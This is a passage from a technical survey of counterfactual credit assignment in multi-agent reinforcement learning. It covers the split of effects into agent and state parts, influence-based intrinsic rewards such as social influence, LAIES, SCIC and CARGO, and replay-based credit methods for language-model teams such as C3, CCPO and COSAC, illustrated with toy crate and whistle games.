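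The split uses a mixed version of the run, which keeps the real action but gives every agent the later actions it would have taken after the alternative. If Y(real), Y(alt) and Y(mix) are the expected outcomes of the three versions, then

Y(alt) − Y(real) = [Y(mix) − Y(real)] + [Y(alt) − Y(mix)]

The first bracket is the total agent-specific effect. The second is the part that passes through the states. In the paper's theorem, this second part is minus a "reverse state-specific effect", which is the loss from going back to the real action while everyone's later behaviour stays as in the alternative run. The proof takes one line because Y(mix) cancels.

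In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. Replacing the ventilation with vasopressors would have saved the patient with a probability of about 0.82. If the patient had still received ventilation, but the AI and the clinician had then acted as they would have after vasopressors, the probability of survival would have been 0.374. So 0.374 of the 0.82 comes through the change in their later actions, and the remaining 0.446 through the patient's state.

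We could just as well have mixed the run the other way, by changing the action first and the agents' later behaviour second. The crate game shows that this can reverse the result. As before, B copies A, both rested in the real run, and A's push would have raised the reward from 0 to 10. The two entries in each cell are the part through the agents and the part through the state:

| What C does | Later actions changed first | A's action changed first |
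|---|---|---|
| C pushes, so one more push is enough | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| C rests, so A and B must both push | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

The theorem uses the order in the first column of results. Both orders are valid, but A's push and B's response produce the effect together, and each order credits all of it to one of them. Averaging the two orders would give 5 and 5 in both rows. For the sepsis patient, we would need one more set of replays to know how much the split of 0.374 and 0.446 depends on the order.

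Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among individual agents. For each subset of the agents, they replay the run with that subset's later actions taken from the alternative run and all other agents' actions from the real one. The Shapley shares always sum to the joint effect, whereas the separate effects through each agent may not. Over 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator, the sum of the effect through the clinician and the effect through the AI differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares follow the same trend with trust as before. In the case above, the AI's later actions get the larger share, about 0.22 of the 0.374.

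The states' part is instead divided according to how much knowing the noise at each step would reduce the uncertainty about that part. For the same patient, nearly all of the uncertainty disappears at step 13. This division helps someone checking the estimate see which step to examine more closely. It is a poor guide to importance, though, because a step whose outcome is certain gets no share even if everything depended on it.

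### A planner made from a language model

The same paper applies the method to a small team that includes a language model. Two actors, trained with reinforcement learning, collect coloured objects in a grid world and deliver them to matching locations. A planner, made from a pre-trained Llama 2 model, sends them instructions on what to pick up and where to take it. An actor receives a random penalty for crossing a coloured cell, which is much smaller if the actor is carrying an object of the same colour.

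In the real run, both actors delivered pink objects and the team earned 183.2. In a replay, Triantafyllou and colleagues made the second actor pick up a green object against the planner's instruction, and the planner responded by sending that actor to the green location. Green objects are worth 30 less, but the second actor incurred 45 less in penalties and the team finished two steps sooner, so the team earned 199.0.

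In the mixed version, the second actor takes the green route while carrying the pink object. It incurs the full penalty of at least 30 on each of four green cells, compared with 10 or 15 in the replay. The part of the effect that passes through the agents is therefore negative, although the total effect is positive. The part that passes through the states is larger than the total. Because the two parts have opposite signs, we can't read them as percentages of the total effect.

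The Shapley division gave the agents' part entirely to the second actor. The first actor got nothing because it never reacted to the change, which seems right. The planner also got nothing, even though its new instruction sent the second actor along the green route. This happens because the method sets each agent's actions directly. Changing the planner's instruction while holding the actors' moves fixed changes nothing in the grid world, and the instruction no longer matters once the second actor's moves are changed directly. A planner that works only through other agents will therefore always get zero, however good or bad its reactions are.

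The method does detect the planner's influence when we change the planner's own action. In a second experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's original instruction from pink to green. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through the agents, specifically the second actor. Anyone evaluating a planner with this method should therefore intervene on its instructions rather than rely on its share of the effect of another agent's action.

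The experiment is a demonstration with one run and two interventions, in an environment built to satisfy noise monotonicity. Every replay requires new responses from the language model, and generating them took over 90% of the computing time.

### Reporting a range

If we can't justify noise monotonicity or any other specific assumption, we can calculate the best and worst answers over all the causal models that fit. The formula for the two icy routes does this for one step. Lally and colleagues derive such ranges for every step of a single agent's run. They can also narrow the ranges by assuming counterfactual stability and that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay.

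The width of the ranges depends on the environment. Without extra assumptions, the average width for a single transition was 0.10 in a grid world where moves usually succeed, 0.14 in a sepsis simulator and 0.65 in a grid world where moves often go wrong. The extra assumptions narrowed the ranges only slightly. Even modest widths can add up over a long run, since each uncertain step leads to more uncertain steps.

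Committing to one model can lead to poor results if the model is wrong. Lally and colleagues compared cautious plans, which do well in the worst case, with plans based on the Gumbel-max model, a popular choice that satisfies counterfactual stability. In the sepsis simulator, the worst-case reward averaged 1,660 for the cautious plans and −85 for the Gumbel-max plans.

These ranges assume that we know the environment's probabilities exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, drop this assumption and estimate the probabilities from recorded runs. For a better policy in the grid world, the average range for the reward it would have earned was:

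| Source of the probabilities | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded runs | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 recorded runs | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the range closer to the one in the last row but can't shrink it beyond that. The remaining gap of 138 comes entirely from not knowing the causal model.

The same paper also searches for the fewest actions that would have had to change for the agent to reach a given expected reward in every model that fits. In one run where the agent walked into a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most replays, but the agent would never have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in over 60% of replays. So the number of mistakes in a run depends on the result we compare it with. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed.

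All of these experiments involve a single agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using ranges in their decomposition as well, but they haven't worked out how. Ranges would be worth computing for the sepsis cases, because a split of 0.374 and 0.446 looks much more precise than the assumptions behind it.

### Explaining, training and blaming

Training doesn't usually require an answer about one particular run. A policy gradient method averages over many runs, and we saw that counterfactuals from every model that fits the data have the same average. In both models of the icy floor, the right route works half the time overall, so an agent would learn the same thing from replays of either one.

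Buesing and colleagues use counterfactual replay in this way to improve a policy. Their program infers the hidden conditions behind recorded episodes, then replays those episodes with different actions. The conditions therefore come from real episodes, whereas a model that generates its own may get them wrong. They tested this on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent sees only about a tenth of the board at a time, and report better results than with standard model-based learning. Moves in that game aren't random, so the program only has to infer the layout of the level, and there is no ambiguity about the noise.

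For agents that act in sequence, *COSAC* (2026) calculates a training signal that resembles the split into agents and states. One part is how much an agent's own contribution exceeds its average. The other is how much its action changes the expected contributions of agents that act later and can see what it did. Both parts are averages over the agents' policies, so calculating them doesn't require inferring the noise in a past run. However, separating the two parts cleanly requires the reward to be a sum of separate contributions, which it isn't in the crate game.

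Training an agent on explanations of single runs can be harmful if we look only at failures. Suppose the left route works 90% of the time and the right route 20%, and an agent goes left and fails. Under some causal models, the right route would certainly have worked in that round, so going left would have a counterfactual effect of −1. But left was the correct choice, and the agent should make it again. The sepsis experiments also start from failed runs and keep the alternative actions that would have helped most. Some of the original actions may have been good decisions followed by bad luck.

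Blame also depends on what the agent could have known. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss this for the clinician who accepted ventilation at step 10. We might expect a clinician to foresee how vasopressors would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would change its later recommendations. If we leave out the AI's share of the effect, the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame. A clinician who had worked with that AI for years might deserve all of the blame, even though the decision would have the same effect.

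## Rewarding influence on teammates and surroundings

Several training methods measure only the first part of an agent-specific effect, which is how much an agent's action changes its teammates' behavior or its surroundings, before any effect on the outcome. They give the agent a bonus, called an intrinsic reward, for large changes. This bonus can guide learning even when the team reward is nearly always zero. But it doesn't measure credit, because an action can change a great deal without making the team better off.

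### The social influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing each other's actions. Suppose agent j sees agent k's action, aₖ, before choosing its own. The influence reward for k is

cₖ = Σⱼ KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | a′, sⱼ) · p(a′ | sⱼ)]

Here sⱼ is what j observes, and the inner sum runs over the actions a′ that k could have taken. The calculation has three steps:

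1. The program looks up j's action probabilities given what k really did.
2. It replaces k's action with each alternative, looks up j's probabilities again, and averages them according to how likely k was to take each action. The result is how j would behave without knowing k's action.
3. It measures the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

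Agent k then learns from α times its ordinary reward plus β times cₖ. Averaged over k's actions, the influence on each teammate equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one action reveals about the other.

The main experiments used two games in which five agents collect apples, each for its own reward. They therefore tested cooperation between agents with separate interests, not the division of a shared reward. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The table shows the total reward of all agents at the end of training:

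| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, a standard algorithm | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, an earlier method | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Inequity aversion penalises unequal rewards, so its agents have to see what the others earn. Agents that could see each other's actions but got no influence reward did worse than agents that got it, so the extra information doesn't explain the gain.

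In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when chasing an apple, so a teammate could tell from its movement that an apple had appeared outside the teammate's view. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or go on eating apples. An agent trained with A3C never opened the box, while one with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs.

### Influence on the surroundings

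In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied agents' effects on their environment instead. Their method is called LAIES (Lazy Agents Avoidance through Influencing External States), where external states are the parts of the environment outside the agents. They define a fully lazy agent as one whose actions have no causal effect on these states, whatever rewards it collects.

LAIES trains a model to predict how the external states will change, then uses it to compare the effects of the agents' real actions with those of alternatives. Each agent gets an individual diligence reward for its own effect and a collaborative diligence reward for the agents' joint effect. In the crate game, the external state would be the crate's position. When all three agents push, replacing any single push changes nothing, so a measure of individual effects would be zero for every agent, but a measure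 of their joint effect would still reflect the crate's movement.

Liu and colleagues designed LAIES for tasks with sparse rewards. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) describes an extreme version of StarCraft in which the team gets +1 for eliminating every enemy, −1 for losing or running out of time, and nothing before that. An untrained team almost never wins, so it has little to learn from. A diligence reward could at least give the agents feedback when they affect the enemy. Liu and colleagues report that LAIES achieved the best results to date on sparse-reward StarCraft and in Google Research Football, a simulated football game.

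This kind of bonus does not depend on whether the effect helps the team. An own goal can earn the same bonus as a goal, because both move the ball. The team reward has to correct this, but agents seldom receive it in sparse-reward tasks.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an agent for changing its surroundings. A learned model predicts how much each component of the state will change after the agent's actual action. The method then subtracts the average change under the agent's own policy, much as COMA's baseline does with returns, and the reward is a weighted sum of these differences. Because the formula uses only the size of each change, moving a crate one metre away from its destination counts as much as moving it one metre closer.

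### Influence that depends on the situation

Agents often can't affect each other at all, for example when two robots are at opposite ends of a room. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reward agents for reaching situations where their actions matter to others. Their method, SCIC, measures agent i's influence on agent j as

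CIⁱʲ = I(sⱼ at the next step ; aᵢ | sᵢ)

Du and colleagues measure agent i's influence on a teammate j as the mutual information between i's action and j's next state, given i's current state. Agent i's bonus is the sum of this influence over its teammates. The bonus depends on the state and not on the action i picks there, because it is meant to measure whether i could affect j, whatever i decides to do. To calculate it, they draw i's actions uniformly at random and use a learned model to predict what would happen to j.

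Du and colleagues compared SCIC with three other methods, including its own base algorithm and a version of the social influence reward, in eight versions of the particle tasks with three to five agents. SCIC led in seven, though only slightly in one of them, and roughly tied in the eighth. It did worse in the one task where they tried taking the actions from stored play instead of drawing them at random.

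Du and colleagues use random actions because the stored play mixes old and new versions of each policy, which can create false links between agents. Random actions don't fully solve this problem, because the model learns from the same stored play. If it picks up the false links, it will reproduce them when given random actions.

### Influence is not contribution

In the original crate game, agents do not see each other's actions, so no agent influences what another does. The social influence reward would therefore be zero for every agent, even though each agent's push raises the team reward by 5 on average.

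The opposite can also happen. Suppose C can't push but can blow a whistle before A and B act. A and B both push if C stays silent, which earns the team 10, and both rest if it whistles, which earns 0. C should therefore never whistle.

If C whistles half the time, its influence on each teammate is 1 bit, or 2 bits in total, whether it whistles or not. If it whistles in only a tenth of rounds, whistling earns 6.6 bits and staying silent earns 0.3. The bonus is larger for whichever action C takes less often, and an agent that always did the right thing would have no influence. With a weight of β = 5 per bit, C would end up whistling in a third of rounds, and the team's average reward would fall from 10 to 6.7. With β = 1, C would whistle in 3% of rounds and the team would earn 9.7.

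SCIC avoids this distortion. If A's and B's next states reveal whether they pushed, C gets a bonus of 2 bits in every round, however often it whistles, so its choice depends only on the team reward. But C would also earn a bonus for going wherever A and B can hear it, even if it has nothing useful to tell them.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in ways that don't help. They argue that messages are safer, because listeners learn only from their ordinary rewards and can ignore a useless message. In their experiments, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. A and B would learn to ignore a whistle that only ever made them lose the reward. But if the whistle sometimes warned of real danger, they would have good reason to obey it, and C could sound some false alarms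 without being ignored.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) found a related problem: agents rewarded for handing things to each other could end up passing them back and forth without making progress.

One remedy is to reward influence only when the team is doing well. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead, once with the agent's real action and once with each of several alternatives. The bonus grows with how much the teammates' predicted futures differ between the real action and the alternatives, and is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage at that step. Yu and colleagues report average improvements of 26.9% on particle tasks and 10.1% on StarCraft over leading earlier methods.

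In the whistle game, this would shrink C's bonus for whistling. But the multiplier is the same for every agent, so an agent that got in the way can still get a bonus if its teammates did well enough at that step. Yu and colleagues say it isn't meant to estimate individual credit.

### CARGO: influence times value

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, weigh each agent's influence on a teammate by the value of what the teammate then did. They apply this to automated cars that merge onto a motorway among human drivers, who are simulated. Agent k's contribution is

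Σⱼ wₖⱼ · Fₖⱼ · Uⱼ

- Fₖⱼ is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of j's actual next action given what k did, and the denominator is the average probability over everything k could have done. F is positive if k made that action more likely and negative if k made it less likely.
- Uⱼ is COMA's advantage for j's next action, which compares its value to the team with the average under j's own policy.
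- wₖⱼ is the method's confidence that k influences j at all, or zero if the evidence is too weak.

A car therefore gets credit for making a helpful action more likely or a harmful one less likely. If its braking prompts another car to merge safely, both factors are positive. If the merge is dangerous, U is negative and the braking car loses credit. CARGO also estimates how much avoidable risk each car creates and corrects the policies of the riskiest cars more strongly.

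Teng and colleagues trained each method three times and tested it in 300 episodes at each of three traffic densities. An episode succeeds if every car that starts on the ramp merges and nobody crashes. The table compares CARGO with the best of seven other methods on each measure, in per cent:

| Traffic | Success, CARGO | Success, best other | Crashes, CARGO | Crashes, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
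| Low | 88.0 | 83.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 50.7 | 48.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| High | 31.0 | 18.7 | 4.7 | 10.7 |

CARGO's lead is clearest in heavy traffic, but even there almost two-thirds of its episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge. The overall scores also reflect the safety corrections. For the distinction between influence and contribution, a more useful comparison comes from medium traffic, where Teng and colleagues changed the bonus:

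| Bonus | Success | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 9.7 |
| Influence only | 34.7 | 12.3 |
| Value only | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Influence times value | 50.7 | 2.7 |

Rewarding influence alone gave worse average results than giving no bonus. With three training runs per version, that difference could be partly noise, but combining the two factors beat using either one by a much larger margin.

The formula has a weakness that the whistle game makes visible. By the time CARGO evaluates A's action, A has already heard the whistle, so the average over A's policy already includes A's reaction to it. If A always obeys, its action is never better or worse than that average, and U is zero. The next table assumes an exact critic, full confidence that C influences both teammates, and logarithms to base 2:

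| How often A and B each obey | Team reward lost by whistling | Credit lost by whistling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| Always | 10 | 0 |

The sign is correct as long as A and B are somewhat unpredictable, so CARGO can teach C to stay silent early in training. But as A and B respond more reliably, C gets less credit even though its effect is growing. Comparing A's action with what A would have done on average across C's alternative actions would avoid this.

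### What each method has to know

| Method | About teammates | About the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | their policies, or a model of how they respond | nothing beyond what the teammates observe |
| LAIES | everyone's actions, for the collaborative reward | which variables are external, and how they change |
| SCIC | their states during training | how an agent's action changes a teammate's next state |
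| CARGO | their observations, actions and policies, and a model of how they respond | the team value of each joint action |

The basic social influence reward requires the influencing agents to act before the others. Jaques and colleagues removed this restriction by having each agent learn to predict the others' next actions. These predictions were less accurate for agents out of sight, so the researchers gave the reward only for influence on visible agents, which may encourage agents to stay close together.

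LAIES requires someone to decide what counts as external, and a poor choice would reward pointless activity. Its collaborative reward also needs more information than some training set-ups provide, so *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used only the individual reward when comparing LAIES with methods that don't use joint actions.

CARGO tries to infer common causes from the last ten steps to avoid counting their effects as influence. Teng and colleagues tested this with three simulated cars. The second car sometimes copied the first, the third sometimes copied the second, and all three tended to follow a hidden preference for one action, such as braking. A version of CARGO that ignored hidden causes often reported influence between cars that didn't influence each other.

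The full method did much better when each car copied the one before it 20% of the time. It found both real links and reported each false one in at most 1% of cases. When copying fell to 10%, it still found the real links more than 90% of the time, but it reported two of the false links in 68% and 57% of cases. The test also favoured the method because the hidden preference stayed the same throughout each run, so earlier steps could reveal it. Earlier steps would not reveal a signal that changed at random at each step.

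## Measuring contributions in teams of language models

CARGO has to estimate how one car's braking changes what the other drivers do, because nobody can return real traffic to the moment before the car braked. We can often return a team of language models to an earlier point in its work. In such a team, one model may write a plan, another carry it out and a third check the answer. If the models read only text and the program saves all of it, we can go back to any message, replace it and let the rest of the team continue to a new result.

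Few researchers have used causal inference to assign credit in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 works up to May 2026. Only two give individual messages their own learning signal, and only one of those, C3, estimates the reward the team would have received with a different message.

### Replaying the team from one message

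Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, developed C3 for teams that get a single reward at the end of a run, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The credit for a message is

E[R | h, a] − E[R | h]

where h is the text the agent had read, a is the message it wrote and R is the final reward. This has the same form as COMA's advantage, but COMA gets the values from a critic that covers every possible action. Nobody can list every possible message, so C3 samples a few and runs them:

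1. The team completes a run with its current policies, and the program saves the trace, meaning the full record of the run.
2. At one message, the program gives the same agent the same text again and has it write n alternative messages.
3. It resets the team to that point, inserts one of the alternatives and lets the later agents finish. It does this c times for each alternative and averages the final rewards.
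4. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.
5. PPO then makes messages with positive credit more likely.

Suppose three language models play the crate game in turn. A is equally likely to push or rest, and it announces its choice before acting. B reads the announcement and copies A nine times in ten. C pushes half the time, whatever it reads. If A pushes, the team fails only when B and C both rest, so it earns 9.5 on average. If A rests, the team succeeds only when B and C both push, so it earns 0.5 on average. The overall average is 5, so A's true credit is +4.5 for pushing and −4.5 for resting.

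If C3 samples two pushes and two rests and runs each many times, a push gets a credit of 9.5 minus the average of 9.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 6. That is too high for this sample, but over many samples the other alternatives average 5, so a push gets 4.5 on average. C3 leaves each alternative out of its own baseline because including it would make the push's credit too small on average.

Counterfactual continuation includes B's reaction to A's message in A's credit, whereas a difference reward would hold B's action fixed. The later agents also make new random choices in every replay, so the method measures an average effect. Despite its name, it does not measure what would have happened in the recorded run with the same random draws.

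### What the trace has to contain

Resetting the text is enough only if the text contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues state the condition as an equation between two distributions:

P(later messages, R | do(message = a), trace) = P(later messages, R | do(message = a), full state)

They sort systems into three cases:

- **Recorded.** The trace contains every relevant variable, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next, and the program restores them all. The credit is then exact apart from sampling noise.
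- **Resampled.** Some random component isn't saved, but the program draws it again from the correct distribution. The credit is still right on average, with more noise.
- **Hidden state.** Something relevant is neither saved nor redrawn, and nothing guarantees that the credit is right.

For example, a coding agent might delete a file during the original run. If the program then resets the conversation but not the disk, the later agents read that the file exists but can't find it. More replays don't help, since they all start from the same wrong state. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming hidden state unless someone can show that a system belongs to one of the other two cases.

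The C3 experiments meet the condition easily because the agents solve mathematics problems without tools or memory, and each prompt consists of the problem, earlier messages and a fixed template. The experiments therefore test how well C3 works when the trace is complete, but not how often traces are complete in teams that browse the web or edit shared files.

### How accurate the credits are

Chen and colleagues checked C3's estimates against reference values that required more computation. They used a two-agent team in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor uses it to write the solution. Both agents are copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At each of 100 test points, the Reasoner wrote four alternative plans, and the researchers ran each plan 16 more times to get the reference values.

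They then measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the plans in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. C3 with four runs per plan reached 0.69, while a critic trained on C3's runs at 400 other points reached 0.29. Two separate references of 16 runs each had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better on this test.

The comparison partly favours C3, because C3 ran the plans it was ranking, while the critic had to judge them without results from running them. The critic was also a small text encoder, and a larger one might do better. But four times as much training data didn't close the gap, so a critic of this kind seems a poor substitute for running the team.

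Chen and colleagues also derive how noisy each credit is. If σ² is the variance of the final reward after a given message, then

Var(credit) = σ²/c + σ²/(c(n − 1)) = σ²n / (c(n − 1))

The first term of the predicted variance comes from the message's own runs, and the second comes from the runs used to calculate its baseline. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. In six kinds of team with 2 to 10 messages per run, the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction.

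This doesn't mean that credit is equally easy to estimate in large teams, because an early message may make less difference there. To measure this, the researchers split the runs for each alternative into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The table covers the first message in each team, with four alternatives and four runs of each:

| Team | Variance in the messages' true values | Variance from noise | Rank correlation between halves |
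|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, one message each | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| The same 2 agents, two messages each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| 3 agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5 agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10 agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent team, the first agent only restates the problem, so it isn't surprising that its wording hardly matters. Based on these figures, ranking those restatements as reliably as the plans in the two-agent team would take roughly 100 runs per alternative in each half instead of two. Chen and colleagues measured only the first message, so later messages in the same team may be easier to rank.

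### Training with C3, and what it costs

In training, C3 can use the same runs to assign credit for more than one message. For each problem, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor wrote four solutions for each plan. C3 used the eight final rewards to credit both agents. This took 10 messages, while eight independent runs would have taken 16.

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. With answers limited to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), the average accuracies over five training runs were:

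| Test | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 500 mathematics problems | 69.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2025, 30 competition problems | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| CMATH, school problems | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K, school problems | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

C3 scores 8.28 points higher than MAGRPO on MATH500, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.48 to 9.08. The other differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

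C3's lead depends heavily on the 512-token limit. When the agents could write up to 2,048 tokens per message, the starting model scored 88.5% on MATH500 before training. Training raised the score to 88.9% with MAPPO and 89.5% with C3. MAGRPO reached 89.0% partway through, then collapsed to 1.9%. Much of the 8.28-point gain therefore probably comes from learning to fit a solution into a short answer. Better credit assignment may speed up that learning, but the result doesn't show that C3 makes the team much better at mathematics.

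The savings in training tokens are clearer. In the longer setting, C3 used 120 million, 37% fewer than MAPPO's 192 million, which is about what we would expect from writing 10 messages instead of 16. With three agents, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

Those savings won't carry over to every team. If we replayed a ten-agent chain separately from each message, with four alternatives and four runs of each, one problem would take 760 messages, 40 to write the alternatives and 720 to continue them. Eight ordinary runs would take 80 messages. A larger team therefore has to share runs between messages, as the two-agent team did, or assign credit to only some messages.

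### Removing an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a simpler comparison in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. Their method, CCPO, compares the team's reward with what the team would have received without one of its agents. In their two-agent team, a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver instead learns from a mixture of the team's result and its own result when it works alone.

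Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent changes what later agents read, so the comparison measures the value of the agent's presence rather than of its message. In the crate game, suppose B pushes half the time when it gets no message from A. Without A, the team needs both B and C to push and earns 2.5 on average. Removal gives A a credit of 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 for pushing and 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 for resting. The true credits are +4.5 and −4.5, so removal overstates both by 2.5.

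The error is the same for every message A could write at that point, so the ranking and the gap of 9 between pushing and resting are still correct. But the size of the error depends on how B reacts to a missing message, a situation B may never have encountered in training. If B always rested without a message, the team would earn nothing, and A would get 9.5 for pushing and 0.5 for resting. Resting would then look slightly helpful, and more runs can't correct this.

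If agents' measured contributions have different offsets, we could misjudge which agent contributed most. But in training, a constant offset doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that COMA's baseline doesn't. Li and colleagues prove this for CCPO, provided the run without the agent doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Subtracting the Solver's reward when it answers alone reduces the noise only if that reward is a better baseline than zero.

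Chen and colleagues measured the offset at 150 points in a three-agent team and looked closely at 52 of them, where A-type early messages strongly influenced the final answer and the alternatives differed in value. At those 52 points the offset averaged only 0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20, on a reward between 0 and 1. Some of this is noise, because the average of 16 runs that each succeed half the time typically differs from the true value by about 0.1.

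CCPO's results are mixed. Li and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each run with the average for a group of runs on the same problem. These are the accuracies with a shared reward and with CCPO:

| Model | MATH500: shared, CCPO | AMC23: shared, CCPO | Gaokao 2023: shared, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0, 61.0 | 20.0, 35.0 | 43.9, 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8, 53.4 | 25.0, 35.0 | 38.7, 39.5 |
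| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4, 77.6 | 57.5, 45.0 | 57.7, 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0, 79.4 | 42.5, 52.5 | 58.7, 57.4 |

Across all the tests with GRPO, CCPO did better in 13 comparisons and worse in 5. With another algorithm, GSPO, it did better in 7, tied in 3 and did worse in 5. Each figure comes from a single training run, and AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a difference of 12.5 points is five problems. CCPO also used more computation, because each removal needs another answer and another check. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim CCPO is the better choice for every model and test.

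GRPO may cancel much of what CCPO adds. If GRPO subtracts the group average from CCPO's credits, the Solver's average reward when answering alone cancels out, and only the random variation around that average remains. CCPO reshapes the credits before this step, which may preserve some of the information. Replacing the Solver's rewards with random numbers of the same average and spread would show how much of it is preserved.

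### Fitting the reward instead of replaying it

C3 needs a new reward for every replay. Getting one takes little effort when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, but a lot when a person judges the result or a robot has to carry out the plan. *COSAC* avoids the need for extra rewards by fitting a model to the rewards the team has already received.

Its target is the sequential aristocrat utility, which adapts Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility to agents that act in turn:

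E[R | actions up to and including agent k's] − E[R | actions before agent k's]

Both averages include how later agents respond. C3 estimates the same quantity, so the two methods differ mainly in how they get there. COSAC works as follows:

1. The team completes N runs and gets one reward for each.
2. The program represents every run as a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each action that each agent could have taken.
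3. Ridge regression finds a value φₖ(a) for each action a of each agent k, so that the values of the actions taken in a run add up as closely as possible to its reward.
4. For each agent, the program has the later agents generate several continuations, some after the agent's real action and some after other actions from its policy. It scores them with the fitted values and doesn't ask for new rewards.
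5. It updates the agents from first to last, so the agents after k still have the policies that produced the original runs.

Since the fitted reward is a sum, the values of earlier actions cancel, leaving a direct effect and a downstream effect. The direct effect is φₖ of the agent's action minus the average of φₖ under its policy. The downstream effect comes through later agents' actions.

In the turn-based crate game, with many runs and very little shrinkage from the ridge penalty, the fitted model values a push at 5 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. The direct effect of A's push is 2.5, half of its value, because A would have pushed half the time anyway. A's push also raises B's chance of pushing from 50% to 90%, which adds 0.4 × 5 = 2. The total of 4.5 matches the true effect exactly, even though the real reward isn't a sum of the agents' separate contributions.

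The fit fails for C, which sees what A and B did before it acts. If A and B made different choices, C decides the outcome, and the true credit for pushing is 5. If they made the same choice, C's action changes nothing. COSAC gives C 0.5 for pushing in both cases, which is correct on average but doesn't teach C when to push.

### When only the combination matters

An additive fit can also miss everything that matters. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1 at random, A first, and the team gets a reward of 1 only if their choices differ:

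| A's choice | B's choice | Reward | Additive fit | Fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The reward averages 1/2 for each action of either agent. The additive fit therefore gives both of an agent's actions the same value, and both agents get zero credit in every run. Zero is right for A, since its choice makes no difference while B chooses at random. But B can see A's choice and could always earn the reward by doing the opposite, so it should get +1/2 when the choices differ and −1/2 when they match.

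We can fix this by adding one entry to the regression for each pair of choices. The four pairs here have fitted values of 0, 1, 1 and 0, apart from a little shrinkage. The general credit formula then gives B the correct +1/2 and −1/2, with no new rewards.

The *COSAC* experiments include a larger version of this game with four actions per agent. Pairs reduced the error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. They also reduced regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward during training, from 0.144 to 0.084. MAGRPO, which uses a shared score, had a regret of 0.104, so COSAC did better than MAGRPO only with pairs.

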